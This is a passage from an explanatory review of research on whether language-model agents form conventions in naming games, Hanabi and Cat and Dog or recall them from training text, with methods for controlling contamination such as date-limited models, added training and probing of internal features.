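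These limits don't carry over to naming games, where Llama 3 70B agents reached consensus in populations of 200, well above the estimated limit of 30. The tasks differ in several ways, including the points for matching, but the length of the prompt matters particularly here. In the opinion experiment, the prompt grows with the group, so an agent can respond differently in a larger group.

Agents in the opinion experiment could also see the group, which gave them a better opportunity to act on a memory that groups end in agreement. For several models, large groups still failed to agree. This is some evidence that the agents were not reproducing remembered outcomes, though they were not instructed to agree, and the models all date from 2024 or earlier.

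### Agents, runs and models

More agents reduce the role of chance within a population, but a run with 200 agents that ends on M is still one result. More runs reduce the uncertainty about how often each name wins. If a name's true winning rate is 60%, the 95% margin of error is about 21 percentage points with 20 runs, 15 with 40 and three with 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues' figure for how quickly 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents agree comes from a single simulation.

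The agents within a run can't count as separate observations, because they influence one another. After a population has converged, its 24 identical answers are a single outcome. The agents aren't independent subjects even before they interact, because they are copies of one model.

Suppose 24 people each lean towards one of two names by ten percentage points, with the direction varying at random from person to person. Their leanings largely cancel out, and the group's average lean is typically only about 10/√24 ≈ 2 points. If 24 copies of a model have a ten-point lean, they all lean the same way, so the average stays at ten points. That shared lean can decide which name the group settles on.

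A thousand runs with Llama 3.1 give a precise estimate of what Llama 3.1 does with a particular prompt and pair of names, but not of what other models do. Support for claims about language models in general depends on how many different models researchers have tested. The 2025 study used four, three of them successive versions of Llama. The follow-up also used four, including Llama 3.1 again. Passaro and colleagues reused the follow-up's stored probabilities, so their network simulations add no new models.

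A wider comparison suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal. Consensus was common in the 24-agent naming games in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, but two of the models formed no convention. Among those that did, the fastest converged about 14 times as quickly as the slowest.

Even agreement across many models would not rule out memorisation, because different companies probably train on much of the same web text, including whatever it contains about coordination games. The models could all recall the same rule, just as copies of one model share a preference for M.

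## Hanabi and coordination between different models

Each naming-game population described so far consisted of copies of a single model. Researchers can also pair different models, using games such as Hanabi. Hanabi has published guides, so a model could recite what a particular hint means as well as the general fact that conventions form.

A community of players on the website hanab.live publishes and teaches a system called the H-Group conventions. For *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the site, all of which follow these conventions. They describe the conventions as techniques that players learn, mix and adapt, so two people who have read the same guide may still use different parts of it.

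If two models had both learned the H-Group system from text, they would share a convention much as two strangers on hanab.live do, but it would not have emerged from their play.

### The Good Touch Principle

In Hanabi jargon, a hint "touches" the cards it points out. Under the Good Touch Principle, players touch only cards that somebody will eventually play.

Suppose the team has started four of the five colour stacks, all but red. One player identifies one of the other's cards as a 1. The deck has three 1s of each colour, so if the receiver can see no others besides those on the table, 11 remain: two in each of the four started colours and three red ones. Taken literally, the hint leaves a 73% chance (8/11) that playing the card would be a mistake. But under the Good Touch Principle, the partner would not give a hint about a 1 in a colour already started, so the card must be red and the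 receiver can safely play it.

The inference is reliable only to the extent that the partner follows the rule. If the partner doesn't know the rule or makes exceptions, the receiver unknowingly faces something like the 73% risk again.

### Conventions in the prompt or from memory

When a language model's prompt contains the Hanabi conventions, its score reflects how well it applies written rules, and what it has memorised hardly matters. If the prompt leaves them out, the model has to recall conventions, work them out or play without any. Comparing the two scores is informative mainly when including the conventions improves the score. If including them makes no difference, the model may already know them or may be unable to use them.

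The benchmark by Dizdarević and colleagues rewards knowledge of the H-Group system, because its test partners play in that style. The researchers made these partners by training programs to imitate the human games, then improving them through reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), with a penalty for drifting from human play. A candidate agent plays 1,000 games with these partners. The researchers' baselines include an agent built on the language model DeepSeek-R1.

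Dizdarević and colleagues keep the partners and all but 3,079 of the games private so that no one can train against the partners. A model could still have read the public guide. In an optional second task, agents predict people's next moves in unseen games. This could help separate knowledge from coordination, because a model might predict an H-Group player's moves well and still not play that way itself.

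In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave their agents the rules and the history of play but left them to supply any Hanabi conventions themselves. Of the earlier work, the paper singles out a 2026 study by Mahesh Ramesh and colleagues, whose strongest language-model agents averaged about 15 of 25 points. Those agents had software that made some of the deductions for them, and they kept their points when a third mistake ended the game, which normally reduces the score to zero. Experienced people score above 20, and the best specialised programs for play with strangers score above 24.

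Hayler and colleagues used a smaller version of Hanabi, with three colours, three ranks and a maximum score of 9. Teams of language models fell well short of the 7.7 points that a specially trained program achieves. Most failures came from partners assuming conventions they did not share. General advice about coordinating with strangers did not raise the scores, although it worked very well in a simpler game.

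### Cat and Dog

In that simpler game, called Cat and Dog, a wall separates two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, chosen at random, and Bob has to name it. Alice controls a light bulb on Bob's side of the wall. The players share one score.

| Alice's move | Bob's move | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the game | None | 1 |
| Removes the wall, at a cost of 5 | Names the animal he can now see | 5 |
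| Leaves the light off or turns it on | Guesses correctly | 10 |
| Leaves the light off or turns it on | Guesses wrongly | −10 |
| Leaves the light off or turns it on | Ends the game | 0.5 |

The light earns the most points if both players know the code, but "on means cat" and "on means dog" work equally well, and the players can't discuss which to use. Let *s* be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intends. If he guesses, signalling is worth

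10*s* − 10(1 − *s*) = 20*s* − 10 points.

Signalling beats the 5 points from removing the wall only if *s* is above 0.75. For strangers with no reason to favour either code, *s* is ½ and signalling earns zero points on average, so Alice should remove the wall.

Hayler and colleagues told the agents how they would be tested with other partners and instructed them to aim for high scores in those pairings. The prompts in the naming games, by contrast, never mentioned a wider population. The Hanabi agents also wrote out their reasoning before each move.

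In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and reasoned that neither code was inherently better. It noted that removing the wall guaranteed 5 points but preferred the chance of 10, because "on" usually goes with the first option, cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called the opposite code the natural one and guessed dog. It did not consider ending the game for half a point. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat, so it did well with a copy of itself and badly with other models.

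The researchers gave each model the same situation 100 times to see what it tended to do. Playing Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw. A light that is always on gives Bob no information, so if he guesses, the pair should win and lose equally often. Grok's games with itself fit this pattern, with an average score of −0.75 (standard error 0.99) and a failure rate of 53%. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases and otherwise tended to turn the light on. It averaged 4.50 with itself and failed in 9% of games.

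Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, did better. As Alice, they removed the wall, and as Bob, they ended the game when they saw only a signal.

Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced the game Cat and Dog and its safe solution in their 2021 paper on off-belief learning, a training method for coordinating with strangers. Several strong models failed to use that solution, even though the paper may have been in their training text. To attribute a model's behaviour to a published solution, one therefore needs evidence that the model recalls the solution when it plays.

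More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Hayler and colleagues added examples of successful coordination in three other games to the prompts. One of these games had payoffs very similar to Cat and Dog's, and its best choice was also a safe option. Agents still failed in some pairings, and GPT-5.2 averaged only 2 points when paired with itself, though each average came from just five games. If models don't reliably transfer a solution from their prompt, there is less reason to assume that they apply one from their training data.

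The models did succeed when given a short instruction to reject any signalling code that an equivalent code could replace. All 16 pairings of four models then scored exactly 5 in every game. Evidently, the models could find the safe move once they were prompted to look out for arbitrary codes.

Newer models vary considerably. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 went from never removing the wall to removing it 74% of the time, and Grok 4.5 went from 26% to 49%. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it only 11% of the time at the highest setting, far less often than GPT-5.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 5 in all 20 of its games as Alice, so it must have removed the wall every time, unlike its predecessor. The failures therefore depend on the model and settings, and a later version may not repeat them.

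### New names, German and an identical partner

Hayler and colleagues also changed the game's wording without changing its payoffs. In one version, Alice chose between a red light and a blue light instead of "on" and "off". GPT models then removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo did so less often. Qwen3-14B also ended the game at once for a single point more often, and even more so in a German translation. Grok, Ministral and GPT-5 mini continued to signal in ways that gave Bob little or no information.

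If the models were recalling the published solution, they should have found it most easily in the familiar version with a light bulb. The two smaller models fit this prediction, but the GPT models showed the opposite pattern. The drop in the smaller models doesn't prove recall either, because two coloured lights might look more like a ready-made code than a bulb that is on or off.

The researchers also tested models whose internal probabilities they could read. Qwen3-14B and OLMo chose much worse moves when the researchers switched off their written reasoning. This suggests that the two models had worked out the safe move rather than simply retrieved it, although writing out reasoning can also help a model remember. The effect is also a reason to be cautious when comparing these results with the 2025 naming-game study, whose agents had to name a letter before writing anything else.

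Telling agents that their partner was an identical copy made matters worse. This information ought to help a model that has a fixed idea of which code is natural, since its copy will have the same idea and they can earn 10 points. But GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. As Alice, it now almost always turned the light on, for both cats and dogs. Qwen3-14B and OLMo removed the wall about half of the time when they saw a dog, down from over 95%.

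The models behaved as if they had a stable code, but they had none. A lit bulb apparently seemed to each agent the natural sign for whichever animal it saw, cat or dog. This matters for the dispute over memorised text because two copies of a model were trained on exactly the same text, yet they can still give a signal different meanings.

### When models write programs instead

Hayler and colleagues also had models write programs that could each play both roles. This lets us compare how a program scores with itself, with another program by the same model, and with programs by other models. The table gives the average scores in Cat and Dog.

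| Model | With itself | With another program by the same model | With programs by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |

The middle column is based on only three pairs of programs per model, so its lower values are very uncertain. Still, programs by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed almost perfectly with others by the same model, without any earlier contact, but did badly with other models' programs. A researcher who tested only copies of Gemini could easily have mistaken this agreement for skill at coordinating.

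Many programs used alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog", but they differed in how they ordered the light's two states. Some paired the cat with "on", while others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 and paired the cat with "off". Alphabetical order can also change with the language. In German, for example, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

The same habit produced excellent results in Tiny Hanabi, a game in which each of two players holds card 1 or card 2. One player chooses A, B or C, and the other sees this choice before responding. In the original 2019 version, players can guarantee the top score of 10 only if the first player chooses A when holding card 2 and C when holding card 1. Hayler and colleagues altered the payoffs so that the opposite code worked equally well and a safe option was worth 8.

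Programs written by different models averaged 9.53 in the altered version, well above the safe score. The models had independently paired A with 1 and C with 2, following alphabetical and numerical order. In the original, the same pairing competed with the best solution. The average across models was 6.48, and the players scored nothing in 31% of games, compared with 3% in the altered version.

So the models coordinated better on the version whose solution they were less likely to have read. But their success almost certainly depended on text, because a language model learns from text that A comes first. Hayler and colleagues found similar results in Hint-Guess, a published game in which one player shows a card to indicate which of the other's cards is the target. Different models, choosing their moves one at a time, usually understood each other, and they used the cards' shared features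 much as people do. This agreement comes from neither a remembered experiment nor interaction.

### A failed hint in small Hanabi

The Good Touch Principle caused one of the failures in the small version of Hanabi. The team had a single life and had already played the yellow 1. GPT-5.2 held a spare yellow 1, which an earlier hint had identified as a 1, and a newly drawn red 1 that it could safely play. Gemini 3 Pro gave the hint "1" again, which touched both cards.

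Gemini reasoned that GPT-5.2 already knew about the older card and would now learn that the new one was also a 1. GPT-5.2 assumed that a cooperative partner would not point to cards the team no longer needed. It concluded that both cards were playable and played the older one, the spare yellow 1, so the team lost its only life and scored zero.

Either principle could have worked if both players had followed it. If Gemini had observed the Good Touch Principle, it would not have touched the spare card. It could have hinted "red", which would have touched only the playable card. If GPT-5.2 had treated the newly touched card as the message, it would have played the red 1. GPT-5.2 also relied on a rule that the two had never established, which was to play the older hinted card first.

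GPT-5.2's assumption matches a published convention, but that doesn't prove it had memorised the guide. Anyone who expects a partner to be helpful might also assume that hints point to useful cards. Gemini may have learned the principle but not recalled it, or it may have treated an already identified card as an exception.

GPT-5.2 took a considerable risk by relying on its assumption. It could see at least two red and two green 1s in Gemini's hand, so the literal evidence left at least a one-in-three chance that the card it played was a useless yellow.

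### Measuring a convention from play

Comparing the literal risk of a play with its result is also the basis of a general measure. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, calculate the probability that each played card will fail, using only what the hints literally say and which cards the player can see. They then subtract how often the cards really failed:

convention gap = average literal failure probability − actual failure rate.

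In one of their examples, hints have narrowed a card down to red or blue and to a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack is at 1 and the blue at 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. Given what the player can see, the card could be any of eight, of which one is a red 2 and two are blue 4s. The literal failure probability is therefore 5/8, or 62.5%. If players made many such plays and failed only 10% of the time, the gap between the literal probability and the actual failure rate would be 52.5 percentage points.

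Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap tends to zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the players use only what they have seen and heard in the game, and the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. If the first two conditions hold, a nonzero gap means that the partner's choices did convey something more.

The measure was applied to recorded human games, simulated games between simple rule-based programs, and agents trained by off-belief learning. Off-belief learning trains agents in levels. Level 1 agents learn to interpret past actions almost literally, and agents at each later level learn to interpret actions as if an agent from the level below had taken them.

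| Players | Average literal failure probability | Actual failure rate | Convention gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Pairs of rule-based programs | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

A positive gap does not prove that the players share a convention. If one player hints only at playable cards and the other always plays the hinted card, the gap will be positive whether or not either understands the other's reasoning. The near-zero result for the rule-based programs is also less informative than it looks, because 82% of their plays were certain to succeed on the literal evidence, and a convention could not have improved those plays.

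The gap depends on both partners. In each human–AI game, a person played with one of three programs, two of which chose hints by considering what the person was meant to do. People failed at 14.4% of their plays with one of these two and 34.4% with the third program, which did not reason about intentions, although the literal risk was similar. The difference persisted when Fukushima and colleagues compared the same people's games with different partners. So what those people had read can't explain it, though the order in which they played with the programs might have contributed.

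When people in human pairs played cards that no hint had touched, 22% of the plays failed, compared with the 69% predicted from the literal evidence. When people had AI partners, 84% of such plays failed, compared with a predicted 72%. They may have read meanings into the programs' actions that weren't there, much as GPT-5.2 did with Gemini's hint. However, the two groups of people came from different sources, so the type of partner may not explain the whole difference.

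In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) broke the gap down by situation to find which conventions produced it. For the level 5 agents, three-quarters of it came from playing a card immediately after a partner had named its colour. Naming a card's colour does not reveal its rank, so the literal risk was 41%, but only 0.8% of these plays failed. Human players had almost the same gap in this situation.

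People and agents differed most on hints that point to one card but signal that the partner should play another, as in the finesse, a convention taught by the hanab.live community. When people played an unhinted card straight after a colour hint had touched a different one, the literal failure probability was 69.6%, but only 5.7% of the plays failed. Agents at every level almost never made such plays. People's gaps followed nearly the same pattern across situations in the games that Dizdarević and colleagues released (correlation 0.97), though both sets of games come from the same community.

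The main findings of both papers concern people, rule-based programs and agents trained by reinforcement learning. They don't establish how much language models rely on conventions, but they suggest how to measure it. The finesse would be a better test of memorisation than the overall gap. The gap would not reveal memorisation, because the off-belief agents reached 21.7 points without human data. If language models used the finesse often and successfully, with no guide in their prompts and no earlier games together, they would very probably have learned it from text. Occasional use would be weaker evidence, since a puzzling hint might lead a careful player to the same move.

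Forbidding a published convention to see whether the score drops would be a less reliable test. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped level 5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the average score fell only from 24.10 to 22.07, because many of the blocked plays reappeared a turn later. Blocking the eight situations that contributed most to the gap lowered the score by 1.84 points when they were blocked together, but the drops from blocking each one separately added up to only 0.77. A model barred from one memorised convention could similarly convey much of the same information another way.

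### Explaining agreement and failure across models

When different models coordinate on the first attempt, they may have learned the same convention from text or reasoned their way to the same choice. The Tiny Hanabi programs did some of both, reasoning from an alphabetical order they all knew. No convention forms between the players in any of these cases, so cross-play that ends after one round can't show emergence.

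Failure can also have several explanations. It shows that the players didn't apply a common convention in that game, but each may have memorised a different one, or the same one with different exceptions. Reading could even contribute to failure, because a model that has read that players can coordinate through signals may try to signal in Cat and Dog, where it has no good reason to expect its partner to understand.

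Repeated play gives partners a chance to learn from each other. Hayler and colleagues turned Cat and Dog into a ten-round game in which Alice uses a square or a circle to tell Bob which of two levers is correct. The safe option yields 50 points in total, and perfect signalling yields 100. When the models played with copies of themselves and chose their moves one at a time, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. Some of this success may have come from codes that both copies already favoured.

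A harder version largely removes that possibility. Alice presses one of two buttons, and each button shows Bob one of the two shapes. The pairing of buttons and shapes is random but stays fixed during the game. Alice doesn't see the shape, Bob doesn't see the button, and neither knows the pairing. So a code that both players had read couldn't tell Bob what a circle meant in the first round. He could learn it only by comparing the shapes with the correct levers in earlier rounds. Grok still averaged 82.0 and GPT-5.2 averaged 77.0, above the 50 points they could get without learning anything.

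This is good evidence that the agents established a code during play. With the instruction that had solved Cat and Dog, both models' scores fell to about 50 points in both repeated versions, because the models kept choosing the safe option and never established a code.

Ready-made codes can hinder coordination between programs written by different models. In the plain repeated game, Gemini's program paired the circle with the blue lever because both come first alphabetically, while Grok's paired the square with blue because the prompt listed both first. Each model had described its choice as one that others would naturally make. If neither program adapts, such a pair loses 10 points every round. Programs by different models averaged 25 points in this version but 51 in the version with hidden links, where they had to learn from earlier rounds or play safe. Both averages are uncertain, and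 the higher one only matches the score for playing safe.

The models could still have succeeded in the harder version by recalling a general rule from their training text, such as "Find out what your partner's signals mean before relying on them", which does not favour any particular code. Pairing different models does not rule this out, since their training texts probably overlap. Changing the partner also changes many things about the pair besides how much training text they share.

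## Controlling what the model could have read

Changing an agent's partners or prompts doesn't change the text its model was trained on. Barrie and Törnberg therefore call data leakage in this kind of simulation intractable "without strict control over the training data". Researchers can get part of that control by training models on selected text. They can also design games in which agents that relied on memorised literature would reach the wrong result. Most of the tools for this now exist, but nobody appears to have combined them in a convention experiment.

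### New games and invented words

A model has nothing specific to remember about a game that no text describes. Agents that merely reproduced published results should fail to coordinate in it, while agents that responded to their partners could still settle on a shared choice. Barrie and Törnberg suggest such a test but note that a new game has no human results to compare with. Researchers would have to invent a game that captures something interesting about people, then show that models and people play it alike.

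Their objection applies only to claims that language agents behave like people, and researchers can meet it by having people play the new game.

Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Shared Languages*, came close to doing this with an artificial language that had to cover 27 pictures differing in shape, colour and number. Players first learned made-up words such as "pikuku" and "watopo" for 15 of the pictures. They then took turns labelling a picture for a partner, who had to pick it out from four. Fifteen pairs were two people, and another 15 were a person and Llama 3 70B. The researchers compared these with simulated pairs of Llama agents from an earlier study.

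Human pairs, Llama pairs and mixed pairs all developed vocabularies that let them communicate reliably. The Llama pairs' languages varied less and more often reused the same label for different pictures. Mixed pairs developed languages closer to those of the human pairs. If Llama had only been reproducing published results from human experiments, the Llama pairs should have produced more human-like languages, although an imperfect reproduction would also differ from the human languages.

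This game is only partly new. Its words were new, but its task follows experiments with people going back to at least 2008, in which made-up languages became more regular as people learned and used them. A model couldn't have memorised the meaning of "pikuku", but it could have read that such languages become regular. The players also started from a ready-made language and worked in pairs, so the experiment can't show how a convention spreads through a population.

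Researchers can also make a familiar game harder to recognise by leaving out its rules. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, using a game in which agents harvest a shared resource that can run out. They argue that models are more likely to retrieve behaviour from their training when they can see how actions are linked to rewards. They therefore gave the agents no payoff table, so the agents had to learn the consequences of their choices by playing.

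To make up for the lack of human results, they also ran the game with simple rule-based agents before using language models, and checked that it reproduced known findings about people, such as the decline of cooperation when punishment is removed. Rule-based agents aren't trained on text, so memorised text can't have influenced that check.

In a naming game, the equivalent would be to show agents their points without explaining how they earned them. But agents could soon infer the rule from a record in which every match earned 100 points and every mismatch lost 50. A new game is also useful only for a limited time, because later models may train on its description and results once researchers publish them.

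Even in a completely new game, a model could apply a general rule it had read, such as "do what your partners have lately been doing".

### Models trained on old text

Another approach is to keep the game the same and change the model's training data. If agents need the research literature to form conventions, a model trained without it should fail where a comparable model trained with it succeeds. Otherwise, both should succeed.

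Several groups have recently trained models only on text from before a certain date, mostly to study history or to test forecasts without hindsight. None of these projects reports a convention game. The table shows which parts of the literature their cutoffs exclude. (A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers in a model, and their total is a rough measure of its size.)

| Model | Parameters | Training text ends | Literature written too late for it |
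|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | Lewis's *Convention* (1969), the naming-game papers and all the experiments |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | The same |
| DatedGPT, earliest version | 1.3 billion | 2013 | The experiments with people (2015 and 2018) and with language models |

*DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve models with yearly training-data cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Luc Steels's early work on naming games dates from 1995 and the minimal naming game from 2006, so even the 2013 model's training data could have included both. Comparing the 2013 and 2024 models would test only whether training on text about the experiments with people makes a difference. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) offers a similar family of chat models with published parameters, so other researchers could repeat an experiment on exactly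 the same model.

Talkie is more useful because it has a "modern twin". *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports that talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931, and the twin on text from the web, with the same architecture and amount of computation. Populations of each could play the same naming game. If only the twin's population converged, something in the modern text would be responsible, though not necessarily the literature on games, since the web contains much else written after 1930.

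A cleaner comparison would train two models on the same modern collection of text, with only the literature on coordination removed for one of them. Nobody seems to have published such a pair. The filtering would be difficult because people discuss driving on the right or meeting at a restaurant in many contexts, and a filter that removed every such passage would also remove much unrelated text.

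Old text also discusses conventions. David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature*, from 1739–40, describes two rowers who keep time by convention without promising each other anything. Levine and colleagues used etiquette manuals, which are largely guides to following conventions, to train talkie to answer questions. If talkie populations converged, that would show that convergence doesn't require the modern research literature, but the models could still have learned to fit in with others from older books.

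#### Leaks and weak models

A cutoff date also doesn't exclude all later text, because modern introductions and footnotes get into old books and some documents carry the wrong date. When asked about 1936, talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as the American president. The 13-billion-parameter version also showed some knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany. Facts this famous are more likely to leak than a paper on naming games, but researchers would still need to check directly for such papers.

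Modern models can also influence a historical one during the training that teaches it to follow instructions. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to produce practice conversations. They acknowledge that this affects talkie's behaviour, and report that an earlier version spoke in lists after this training. This is a serious problem for a convention experiment, because the comparison of raw and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 suggested that such training helps to produce the habit of repeating a successful name. That would make it the worst stage at which to involve a modern model.

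Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took more care over this stage with TypewriterLM, the model described in *A Language Model from 1913*. Every answer in its instruction data comes from a pre-1914 document and may contain only words from the source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the". However, Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, which human reviewers then checked. A version of TypewriterLM trained on those examples wrote the questions for nearly 288,000 more.

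Historical models avoid contamination but are weak. On ARC-Challenge, a set of four-choice school-level science questions, TypewriterLM scored 27.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Talkie scored 35.6%, and Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, scored 51.6%. A historical model that fails to form a convention may simply not have understood the instructions. The original prompt is especially unsuitable because it shows past rounds as a computer data record, a format nobody used in 1913. The version in ordinary prose would be fairer. However, Levine and colleagues found that talkie performed about as well as its twin on basic language and number tasks, and a naming game requires little more than those skills.

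Convergence would therefore be more informative than failure in this comparison. If a historical population converged, that would be good evidence that agents can do so without having read the literature. Failure would be weak evidence that they need the literature, unless the same model had first shown that it understood the game by answering questions about the rules and scores.

### Giving every model the same reading

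Researchers who can't remove a model's knowledge can give the same knowledge to every model they compare. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, did this with 56 models and two widely used tests, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (mathematical word problems). Before this step, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 higher on GSM8K than older models trained with the same amount of computation.

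The newer models might have been more capable or had more training on that kind of task. To find out which, the researchers gave all 56 models the same additional training on relevant examples, about 100,000 for the multiple-choice test and 600,000 for the mathematics. Both gaps shrank to half a point.

They then checked the method by deliberately creating a gap. Giving the extra training to only some copies of the older models produced differences of 8.6 and 22.3 points. When they trained both groups further on the same material, the differences fell to 0.6 points on each test.

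Newer models had no advantage on two other tests when the researchers scored each possible answer by the probability the model gave it, but they did better when the same questions were multiple-choice. The newer models had therefore probably become better at multiple-choice questions rather than memorised the answers. Similarly, a model might have had practice at games set out in a prompt without having memorised anything about naming games.

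In a convention experiment, researchers would train Llama, Qwen and the other models on the same descriptions of naming games before running the games. If the models had differed because some were trained on more text about such games, their populations should become more alike, for instance in how fast they agree or how large a committed minority is needed to overturn a name. If the differences remained, unequal exposure to text about the games would be an unlikely explanation.

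After the adjustment, every model has read about the game, so researchers can use this method to explain differences between models but not to find out what an unexposed model would do. The extra training might also erase differences unrelated to games. For instance, examples that used the letters Q and M equally often could weaken a preference for M. Training a second set of copies on unrelated text of the same length would help to detect such side effects. The training examples should also use names that don't appear in the experiment.

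(In the title of the paper, "emergence" means that an ability appears suddenly as models get larger. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this effect gradually disappears with training on the task. Their finding doesn't concern the emergence of a convention from interactions within a group.)

The check on the method may be more useful here than the method itself. Researchers choose which copies of a model get the extra training, so they control that exposure and don't have to guess what a company put in its training data. They could train one copy of a historical model on texts about how naming games end and another on texts about how players move. Any difference between the two copies would come from the added texts or from chance variation in training.

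### Looking for knowledge inside the model

Barrie and Törnberg mention two ways of detecting what a model knows without asking it. They call it an open question whether either would help with simulations like these.

The first is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. If a text has *n* tokens and the model gives each one probability *pᵢ* in view of those before it,

perplexity = exp[−(1/*n*) Σ ln *pᵢ*].

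A perplexity of 28 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely tokens. Texts from a model's training data tend to have lower perplexity. Models divide text into tokens differently, so comparisons between models often use bits per byte, which is −Σ ln *pᵢ* divided by ln 2 and by the text's length in bytes.

The developers of the date-limited models use measures like these to check the models' cutoffs. Levine and colleagues ran nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events through talkie and found that its surprise rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise after the cutoffs of several historical models, while the surprise of Llama 3.1 8B stayed fairly flat across the centuries.

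One could test for knowledge of naming games by comparing two endings for the same description, one in which the group agrees on a name and one in which it stays divided. In an invented example, each ending is 80 bytes long, and a modern model needs 1.2 bits per byte for the first and 1.4 for the second. The total difference is 16 bits, so the model assigns the first ending 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, times the probability of the second. A much smaller difference in a historical model would suggest that the modern one had learned the result from recent text. However, the first ending may be more probable only because sentences about agreement are more common. Repeating the comparison with endings about an unrelated group would help to correct for that.

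The second method looks at the model's internal activity. At each point in a text, a model represents what it has processed so far as a long list of numbers, *x*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to approximate this list as a sum of a few features from a large collection:

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *fᵢdᵢ*,

where *b* is a constant, each *dᵢ* is a feature, and nearly all of the strengths *fᵢ* are zero at any one time. Researchers work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it. They could look for one that responds to passages about coordination games but not to other passages about two people. Then they could see whether it is active when an agent is about to choose a letter.

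Checking which of the model's internal features are active would improve on recognition questions, because it examines the model while it plays. But an active feature might still have no effect on the choice. An agent whose record shows five matches on M may pick M because it has memorised the rule that players should repeat a success, or because M is the most frequent letter in its prompt. A feature for coordination games could be active in either case. Perplexity has the same weakness, because it too measures only what a model has learned.

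To find out whether the knowledge affects the agent's choices, researchers would have to intervene on it. They could set the feature's strength to zero and measure the choices again. Llama 3.1 agents repeated a successful name 99.4% of the time after one interaction. Suppressing the feature should lower that rate towards 50% if the feature causes this repetition, and barely change it if the feature plays no part.

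Either result would leave some doubt. A fall could mean the feature also helps the model understand the payoffs. No change could mean other features carry the same knowledge, much as Hanabi programs barred from one convention conveyed some of its information another way. Suppressing unrelated features that are just as active would show whether a fall was specific to this one. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which Meta provides for Llama but Anthropic does not for Claude.

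### Games in which the familiar ending is wrong

If the payoffs are changed so that the usual outcome scores badly, a model that recalls the literature should behave differently from one that adapts to the game, so it matters less whether the model knows the literature. The altered prisoner's dilemma described earlier works this way. The equivalent naming game would award 100 points for choosing different names and deduct 50 for choosing the same one.

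With two names and random pairing, however, successful adaptation would look almost the same as chance. A group of 24 does best by splitting evenly, 12 on each name. Each agent then shares its name with 11 of its 23 possible partners, so 47.8% of interactions are matches, compared with 50% when agents choose at random. Telling these rates apart would take roughly 2,000 interactions, and an agent that hadn't understood the rules would seem to have adapted well.

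Changing who meets whom solves this problem. For example, the agents could be divided into two teams of 12, with each agent paired only with members of the other team. This example doesn't come from any of the studies.

| How the game ends | Matches | Average points per interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the same name | 100% | −50 |
| Agents choose at random | 50% | 25 |
| Each team settles on its own name | 0% | 100 |

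The last of these endings is also a convention, because it doesn't matter which team uses Q as long as the other team uses M. Relabelling the names for one team turns the game into an ordinary naming game between two teams. A population that converges under the usual payoffs should therefore split about equally fast in the reversed game, provided its agents respond to points and have no strong preference for a letter.

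Published data allow a more detailed prediction for single agents. Flint Ashery and colleagues measured how Llama 3.1 agents chose between Q and M after one ordinary interaction. In the reversed game, the same agents might respond as they did before to either the letters in their record or the points, which would lead to opposite choices.

| Played, observed | Points in the reversed game | Chance of M if agents respond to the letters | Chance of M if agents respond to the points |
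|---|---|---|---|
| Q, Q | −50 | 0.003 | 0.951 |
| M, M | −50 | 0.990 | 0.005 |
| Q, M | 100 | 0.951 | 0.003 |
| M, Q | 100 | 0.005 | 0.990 |

For example, an agent that plays Q and sees Q has just lost points. If it had learned only to copy its partner, it would stay with Q. In the ordinary game, the corresponding loss occurs when the agent plays Q and sees M, after which it chose M with probability 0.951.

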